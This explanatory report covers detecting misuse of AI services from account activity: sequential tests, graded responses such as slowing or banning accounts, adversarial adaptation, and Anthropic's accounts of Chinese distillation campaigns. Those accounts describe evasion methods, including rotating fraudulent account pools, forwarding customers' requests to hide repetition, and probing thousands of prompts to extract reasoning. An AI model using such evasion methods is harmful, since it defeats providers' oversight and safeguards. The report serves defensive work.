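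In one day's traffic at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the test flagged all 121 known scanners after they had contacted an average of four addresses. The laboratory's existing detector needed about 21. The new test wrongly flagged 30 of 2,811 apparently harmless visitors, nearly all of them web crawlers and proxies, which pass on other people's traffic.

This is strong evidence that early flags are possible when single events are informative, but the conditions were favorable. About 22 percent of the computers in this comparison were malicious. Jung and colleagues had labeled most of those as suspects because their connections kept failing, which is the same sign the test uses. They call their argument "nearly circular". No known event separates misuse of an AI service from ordinary use as sharply.

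### Waiting for another signal

Because so few users are hackers, it can be better to wait before acting on a flag. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* calculates how long a company should wait after a detector's signal. The best policy is hard to implement in many situations, but in simulations a simpler, shortsighted version did better than common rules such as acting after a fixed number of signals.

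The cross-account monitor that Brown and colleagues built has a likelihood ratio of 45. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, one flag raises the probability of misuse to 0.45 percent. A second independent flag with the same ratio would raise it to 17 percent, and a third to 90 percent.

The cost of waiting is the harm that a real campaign does before the next signal. If *p* is the current probability of misuse, waiting is worthwhile as long as

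*p* × harm during the wait < (1 − *p*) × cost to an innocent customer × chance that the next check clears that customer

The monitor flags about 1.5 percent of harmless conversations. After one flag, waiting is therefore the better choice unless the harm during the wait would exceed about 219 times the harm of acting against an innocent customer. After two flags, that threshold falls to about five times the harm of acting against an innocent customer, and after three, to about a ninth of it.

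A security tester whose work sets off the monitor on Monday will probably set it off again on Tuesday, so the second flag adds much less information than calculated. Asking about the purpose of the work would usually add more.

The order of events could help a provider decide how long it can wait before acting. An account that has just scanned a network may be many steps from doing damage, while one that has logged in with stolen passwords may be a single step away. *Incentive-Based Modeling and Inference of Attacker Intent* proposes a similar approach, in which defenders predict an attacker's next actions and the likely harm, then respond before the attack reaches a later stage.

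### Cheaper responses can come sooner

A student wrongly flagged in a course might receive a message offering help, which they can ignore. An AI service could slow an account down, ask its owner a question, restrict certain tools or ban the account. The provider needs less evidence for a response that would do less harm to an innocent customer.

Wu and colleagues give an example from a chemical plant, where an accident costs $1,000 to clean up and an engineer can prevent it for $200. The break-even point is four false alarms for each correct one, not five as they state, because responding to the correct alarm also costs $200.

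The next table uses invented costs for an AI service, with the same base rate of 1 in 10,000 and the same 0.1 nats per event. It assumes that the provider responds as soon as the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost to innocent customers, and that the program keeps adding up evidence without ever clearing an account.

| Response | Harm prevented ÷ cost to an innocent customer | Probability of misuse needed | Average events in misuse before the response | Harmless accounts ever affected |
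|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Slow down | 1,000 | 0.1% | 23 | up to 10% |
| Question | 200 | 0.5% | 39 | up to 2% |
| Restrict | 40 | 2.4% | 55 | up to 0.4% |
| Ban | 2 | 33% | 85 | up to 0.02% |

The provider could slow a campaign down after about 23 events but would have to wait for about 85 before a ban. Acting early would also slow up to one harmless account in ten at some point (last column), so the delay would have to be a very small nuisance.

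Somayaji and Forrest (2000), in *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays*, built a graded response of this kind for the system-call sequences that Forrest had studied earlier. Their program counts the unfamiliar calls among a process's last 128 and delays each new call, and the delay doubles with each unfamiliar call counted. At the setting they used in their attack tests, one unfamiliar call delayed each new call by 0.08 seconds, four delayed it by 0.64 seconds, and ten would delay it by about 41 seconds.

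An attack that used the mail program sendmail triggered so many unfamiliar calls that the delays lasted at least two hours, which effectively stopped it. A break-in through a hidden password triggered only five unfamiliar calls. The delays slowed the intruder's connection, but keeping the intruder out required a harsher response that prevented the process from starting other programs. False alarms were usually a minor nuisance, but those affecting the software that controls the display could freeze a user's whole session.

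Delaying requests would also give an AI provider time to investigate. Reducing the sequential test's false positive rate from 1 percent to 0.001 percent takes about 55 more events. An agent sending three requests a second completes those in 18 seconds. With a delay of 30 seconds per request, they would take almost half an hour, long enough for a reviewer to look at the account. *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections* (Schechter, Jung and Berger, 2004) similarly combined a sequential test with a limit on how fast a computer can open new connections.

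Automatic responses also have limits. Jung and colleagues ran a version of their test that included worms and found nearly 14,000 scanners in one day at the Berkeley laboratory, where the existing detector had found 122. The laboratory's address-blocking system could not handle thousands of new blocks a day.

### Accurate warnings in Wisconsin

An early and accurate flag is useful only if the response works. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin ran a system that predicted which students in grades 5 to 8 would fail to finish high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared the system's predictions with what happened to about 215,000 students.

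Wisconsin's dropout algorithm ranked students well. Nearly 97 percent of those it labeled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83 percent of the moderate-risk group. But just under 70 percent of the high-risk group also graduated on time, and the label itself may do harm. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) quotes Kennise Perry, a former student who thought her schools had probably considered her high-risk, as saying "you're not even giving them a chance."

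To test whether the high-risk label helped, Perdomo and colleagues compared students whose scores were just above or below the cutoff. These students had almost the same predicted chance of graduating, but only those on one side received the label and were supposed to get help first. The label appeared to raise the chance of graduating on time by about 5 percentage points, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from a decrease of 2 points to an increase of 12, so the label may have had no effect.

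One possible reason is that schools did not know what to do with the scores. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the predictions and did not systematically record how they responded.

Perdomo and colleagues also question whether schools needed individual predictions. They trained one model on facts about schools and districts and another that also used each student's own records. Each model picked out the 11 percent of students it ranked most at risk. In the first model's group, 68 percent graduated on time, compared with 61 percent in the second's. Because many students in both groups did not graduate on time, they argue that the same help would produce about as many extra graduates in either. They conclude that the main obstacle is finding help that works, but warn that the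 result depends on how strongly Wisconsin's districts are segregated by income.

In dropout prevention, some programs target whole schools. An AI provider could similarly apply a safeguard to everyone who uses a risky tool, such as an identity check before an agent may scan a network. Misuse is much rarer than dropping out, so nearly everyone inconvenienced by the check would be innocent, and it would have to be quick and easy to complete.

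A provider has more power over an account than a school has over a student's life, since it can close the account. It could measure whether bans reduce misuse by comparing accounts just above and just below its ban cutoff. But it would have to count later misuse by the same people under new accounts. Otherwise every ban would look like a success, because banned accounts show no further activity.

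## How adversaries change the patterns, and what defenders can do

A pattern that separates misuse from ordinary use today may not do so next month. Once a provider starts banning accounts that show the pattern, some of their owners leave and others return with different habits. Harmless customers don't change their behavior, because they don't know the pattern matters. The pattern therefore becomes rarer in misuse but not in ordinary use, so its likelihood ratio falls.

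### One round of adaptation

The invented refusal pattern occurred in 80 percent of misuse accounts and 10 percent of ordinary ones. Suppose a provider has 20,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to misuse campaigns. It flags every account with the pattern, and reviewers correctly ban the 80 misuse accounts among them. The owners of 20 banned accounts give up. The owners of the other 60 open one new account each, and 16 of these new accounts still show the pattern while 44 don't. Together with the 20 misuse accounts that never showed the pattern, this leaves 80 misuse accounts active.

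| | Before the bans | After the bans |
|---|---:|---:|
| Misuse accounts | 100 | 80 |
| Misuse accounts with the pattern | 80 | 16 |
| Support in misuse | 80% | 20% |
| Support in ordinary use | 10% | 10% |
| Likelihood ratio | 8 | 2 |
| Accounts flagged | 2,070 | 2,006 |
| Precision | 3.9% | 0.8% |

The reviewers have almost as much work as before, but they now check about 125 accounts to find one that belongs to a campaign, up from 26.

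The old figures also become misleading for accounts without the pattern. Before the bans, 20 percent of misuse accounts and 90 percent of ordinary ones lacked it, so its absence divided the odds of misuse by 4.5. Afterward, 80 percent of misuse accounts lack it, so its absence should divide the odds by only about 1.1. A provider that kept using the old figures would underestimate the odds of misuse by a factor of four for the 44 accounts that had changed.

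The ratio can fall whether the bans worked or failed. If all 80 owners had left for good, for example, no misuse account would show the pattern and the ratio would be zero. To tell whether the bans worked, the provider needs an estimate of misuse that doesn't depend on the pattern.

Detectors based on system calls also lost some of their value, because intruders learned to imitate normal sequences.

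### Adversarial classification

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modeled this problem as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Let *x* be the event sequence that an actor would naturally produce and *x′* an altered one that the classifier would accept as harmless. The change costs the actor *C*(*x*, *x′*), and going undetected is worth *G*. The actor looks for the cheapest *x′* and switches to it if

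*C*(*x*, *x′*) < *G*

A classifier that knows these costs can work out what each natural sequence would turn into. It then replaces the old probability of seeing *x′* in misuse with

*P′*(*x′* | misuse) = Σ *P*(*x* | misuse)

where the sum covers every *x* that the actor would turn into *x′*, plus *x′* itself if the actor would leave it alone. The probabilities for ordinary use stay the same, since honest users don't adapt. In tests on email spam, a classifier that anticipated the spammer's changes did much better than a standard one.

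At the provider above, this calculation would correct the misleading figures for accounts without the pattern. It could not restore the ratio of 8, because the pattern no longer separates the two groups well. To separate them again, the provider needs a pattern that is hard for misuse operators to give up. Suppose 60 percent of misuse accounts and 5 percent of ordinary ones send over 1,000 requests a day, a likelihood ratio of 12. An operator who needs millions of answers would struggle to reduce that volume, so the pattern should last longer than a habit of rewording refused requests.

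The model assumes that each side knows the other's costs and that nobody has tampered with the original training data. But an AI provider can only guess what a campaign is worth to its operator, and some of the provider's examples of misuse come from people who had already adapted to earlier detectors.

Adapting can also become easier for adversaries over time. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents rebuilt its malware after security products detected it. Detection used to slow such groups down, and Anthropic warns that they may now be able to adapt faster than defenders can respond.

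A safeguard can be useful even if an actor gets around it, as long as doing so puts the actor at a disadvantage. Anthropic found a researcher in a country it doesn't serve who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about bird flu over several weeks. Anthropic's classifiers block high-risk biology on its stronger models, so all of the work used its weakest class of models. Anthropic estimates that the help was mainly clerical.

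### The distillation campaigns

The best-documented adaptation on an AI service involves distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic forbids others to train competing models on Claude's answers without permission, and it doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It gives an example prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Any business might send such a prompt, but in the campaigns, variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds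 of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

Anthropic recognized the campaigns by their volume, repetition and coordination across accounts. It doesn't mention the order of events within an account, so the case is better evidence for analyzing accounts together than for mining event sequences.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model of its own, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. MiniMax wanted better answers and was not necessarily trying to avoid detection, but a pattern tied to requests for the older model would still have lost nearly half of its events in a day.

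In September, Anthropic reported campaigns by seven Chinese companies since the first disclosure. The table gives the five for which it published totals.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Alibaba | May–July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May–July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
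| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

At its peak, the Alibaba campaign produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, and the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

The campaign appears to have grown even after Anthropic identified it. In June, The Standard reported on a letter in which Anthropic told two US senators that it had counted 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, an average of 640,000 a day. If the September total covers the same kind of traffic, at least 122 million exchanges came after June 5, or about 2.2 million a day. The growth would be smaller if, by September, Anthropic had traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

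The content of the traffic also changed. According to the September report, Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and saved the answers for training. Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through a network of 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day. Because these requests came from real people with different purposes, they probably lacked the repetition that stood out in February. Anthropic doesn't say that the companies did this to avoid detection.

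SenseTime, another of the seven, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. The events in Anthropic's logs would then be those people's ordinary work, and no pattern in them could reveal what later happened to the answers.

### How well the evidence supports the accusations

These are Anthropic's conclusions about its competitors, and it uses them to argue for export controls on chips. It says that request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and that the timing of MiniMax's campaign fit that company's product plans. Anthropic hasn't published the logs, so outsiders can't check these claims.

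None of the accused companies appears to have answered in detail. Babu reports in *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to Reuters in February. Alibaba did not immediately respond in June either.

One Moonshot employee, Randy Xia, replied to a White House official's related claim that the company had drawn on Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, an item on a Chinese financial news site, quotes Xia as joking that K3 came out 15 days after Fable, so Moonshot must have set a world record. The short gap somewhat weakens the claim about Fable, but it doesn't address the campaigns against older Claude models. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that outside researchers also pointed to a lack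 of evidence.

The Chinese government rejects the accusations. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, translated by Georgetown University's CSET, the commerce ministry says that the claims about K3 lack evidence and that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that the FBI and two other US agencies later accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, and that China's foreign ministry called those accusations unfounded. Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry described distillation as a common and neutral technique. That may be true, but it doesn't settle whether the companies used fraudulent accounts.

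Chinese documents make part of the story more plausible. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) presents a Reuters review of more than 300 papers, patents and other records, including a 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers describe using OpenAI's models to produce training material for smaller Qwen models. This shows that Alibaba has distilled American models, but not that it ran thousands of false accounts on Claude.

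The uncertainty also affects the evidence that adversaries adapt. Anthropic could see one pool of accounts go quiet and another become busier, but its claim that the traffic moved is true only if the same operator used both.

### What an operator cannot easily change

Some features of a campaign are habits, but others, such as volume, follow from its purpose. A company that wants training data needs many answers, so the volume has to appear somewhere in the logs. It may need far fewer than the totals above suggest, though. AsiaOne describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples. Anthropic's February total was about 3,200 times as many exchanges as those 5,000 answers. Anthropic's experiments also produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. The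 Hacker News reports that Google disrupted attempts to extract its Gemini model's reasoning with just over 100,000 prompts. A high threshold for volume would catch the largest campaigns but miss many smaller ones.

The operators' goals have also stayed much the same. In both February and September, Anthropic listed coding, tool use and reasoning among the main targets. A pattern based on what the requests try to obtain could therefore still work after a switch to a new model. But honest software firms want the same skills, so the topic of the requests is weak evidence of misuse unless the provider also finds repetition or coordination.

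Adversaries need time and money to replace payment methods and network infrastructure. Anthropic found shared payment methods and closely coordinated timing among the accounts it traced to DeepSeek. Such links can show that accounts belong together, but they may identify a reseller rather than the company behind the requests. Some accounts in the Alibaba campaign also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

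Operators also reuse what has worked. Anthropic describes a company that tested over 12,000 different requests for extracting Claude's reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority, and the company then based a much larger campaign on the few that succeeded. In Anthropic's two accounts, this is the clearest example of a sequence that could give early warning. A detector could look for thousands of varied requests with many rejections, followed by a surge of requests that resemble the successes. Researchers who test safeguards would match the first half of this pattern but usually not the second. Waiting for the surge would avoid flagging them, but the company would already have begun collecting answers. Anthropic doesn't say whether it noticed the test before the larger campaign started.

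### Small campaigns that repeat little

Small operations have few of these features. The bird flu researcher sent thousands of messages over several weeks, no more than a busy graduate student might send. In another case from the September report, someone used Claude to write an entire grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour. A third user worked on redesigning toxins and wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude's help. None of these people needed hundreds of accounts or sent the same prompt thousands of times.

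Anthropic doesn't claim that these scientists intended harm, which makes the cases even harder to detect. Such a project follows the same order of events as any other biology project, from reading papers to planning experiments and analyzing data. Anthropic concludes that classifiers can't reliably identify intent in this kind of work and that providers should offer the most advanced biological capabilities only to users they have vetted. A detector that uses only event patterns would have even less information than those classifiers, because the patterns leave out the content.

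### Secret patterns and patterns in reserve

Keeping patterns secret makes it harder for actors to know what to change. But every ban reveals something about the detector, so secrecy only delays adaptation. Secrecy also hurts innocent customers, who can't explain their behavior in an appeal if they don't know what triggered the flag, and it prevents outside researchers from measuring the false positive rate. A provider shouldn't rely on secrecy alone, and it may not have to, since the monitor that Brown and colleagues built caught many attackers who knew exactly how it worked.

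A provider can also hold some patterns in reserve. Suppose it has two independent patterns, each appearing in 80 percent of misuse accounts and 10 percent of ordinary accounts, and acts only on the first. After the round of adaptation above, 64 misuse accounts no longer show that pattern. If the actors haven't changed the other behavior, the provider could still catch about 51 of them with the reserve pattern. The drawback is that some misuse continues in the meantime. If the provider had flagged accounts showing either pattern from the start, it would have caught 96 of the original 100 misuse accounts instead of 80, but it would also have flagged 19 percent of ordinary accounts instead of 10 percent.

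The move to a second pool of accounts also suggests delaying bans until investigators have found the whole operation. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organization before acting, instead of banning them one by one. This gives the operator less chance to move traffic to accounts that still work. But the campaign continues while investigators look for the rest of it, and a wrong attribution could cut off every account of an innocent organization.

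### Retraining

Retraining a detector on recent misuse can hide the fact that adversaries have adapted. Suppose the provider above finds misuse only through its old pattern. After the bans, it catches the 16 accounts that still show the pattern and misses the other 64. Every new case it retrains on has the pattern, so support appears to have risen to 100 percent and the likelihood ratio to 10, although the true ratio has fallen to 2.

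The new examples therefore have to come quickly and from outside the detector. Investigators needed ten days to map the 2025 espionage campaign, while the MiniMax operator redirected its traffic in one day. Older cases may not help much if the provider has already deleted their text.

### Identity checks and less useful answers

Identity checks and early flags reinforce each other because the checks make each replacement account more expensive and the flags leave the operator fewer exchanges over which to spread that expense. At the peak rate of the Alibaba campaign, an account that lasted a week would produce about 6,000 exchanges. If a new account cost the operator $60 (an invented figure), that would add one cent per exchange. If the provider caught the account after a day, the added cost would be seven cents per exchange.

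The same $60 would hardly matter to someone who needs only one account. Identity checks also can't stop every fraud; Anthropic found networks that used false identities and stolen keys. The checks require honest customers to hand over personal documents, and some people don't have suitable ones. Anthropic asks for verification when it detects signs of possible abuse. This spares most customers, but the check then depends on how well the detector works.

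A provider can reduce the value of what an operator obtains instead of raising the operator's costs. Claude now summarizes its internal reasoning, which makes copied answers less useful for training. This also makes Claude less useful to honest customers who want to examine the full reasoning. Some companies still extracted the reasoning, and Anthropic has since added more protections.

### Random audits

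Reviewers can examine randomly chosen accounts, whether or not a detector has flagged them. An actor can't avoid selection by changing a pattern, and the results show how well the detector still works. After the bans in the example, an audit of 2,000 accounts would find about eight misuse accounts if reviewers recognized every case. Suppose only two of the eight showed the old pattern. If the pattern's support were still 80 percent, a result that low would occur about once in 800 audits, so the provider could be confident that the pattern had become less useful.

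The audit would take 333 hours at ten minutes per account, and reviewers would read the conversations of almost 2,000 innocent customers. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, they would probably find no misuse.

Defenders can use fewer resources by searching more narrowly. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with state institutions that it considers adversarial and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could have had harmful uses. The search didn't depend on a pattern of events, but it could find only people whose institution Anthropic had identified.

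### Sharing signals between companies

Better defenses at one company can push a campaign toward another. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills after safeguards interfered. Its employees then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, which they thought had weaker protections. A warning from Anthropic could help the other company recognize the campaign. Sharing information has also helped with attribution. Anthropic says partners who had seen the same actors corroborated some of its February findings.

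Shared account names and network addresses stop being useful once a campaign's operator replaces them. Patterns of events might last longer, but companies record different events and would first have to agree on common symbols for them. Sharing also spreads mistakes. If one company wrongly flags a security tester, the tester could lose access to several services, and the other companies would receive personal information about someone who had done nothing wrong.

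A shared flag can also look like more evidence than it is. If a second company flags a customer only because the first sent a warning, the second flag adds no new evidence. Companies that share flags therefore need to record whether each one came from their own logs or from a tip.
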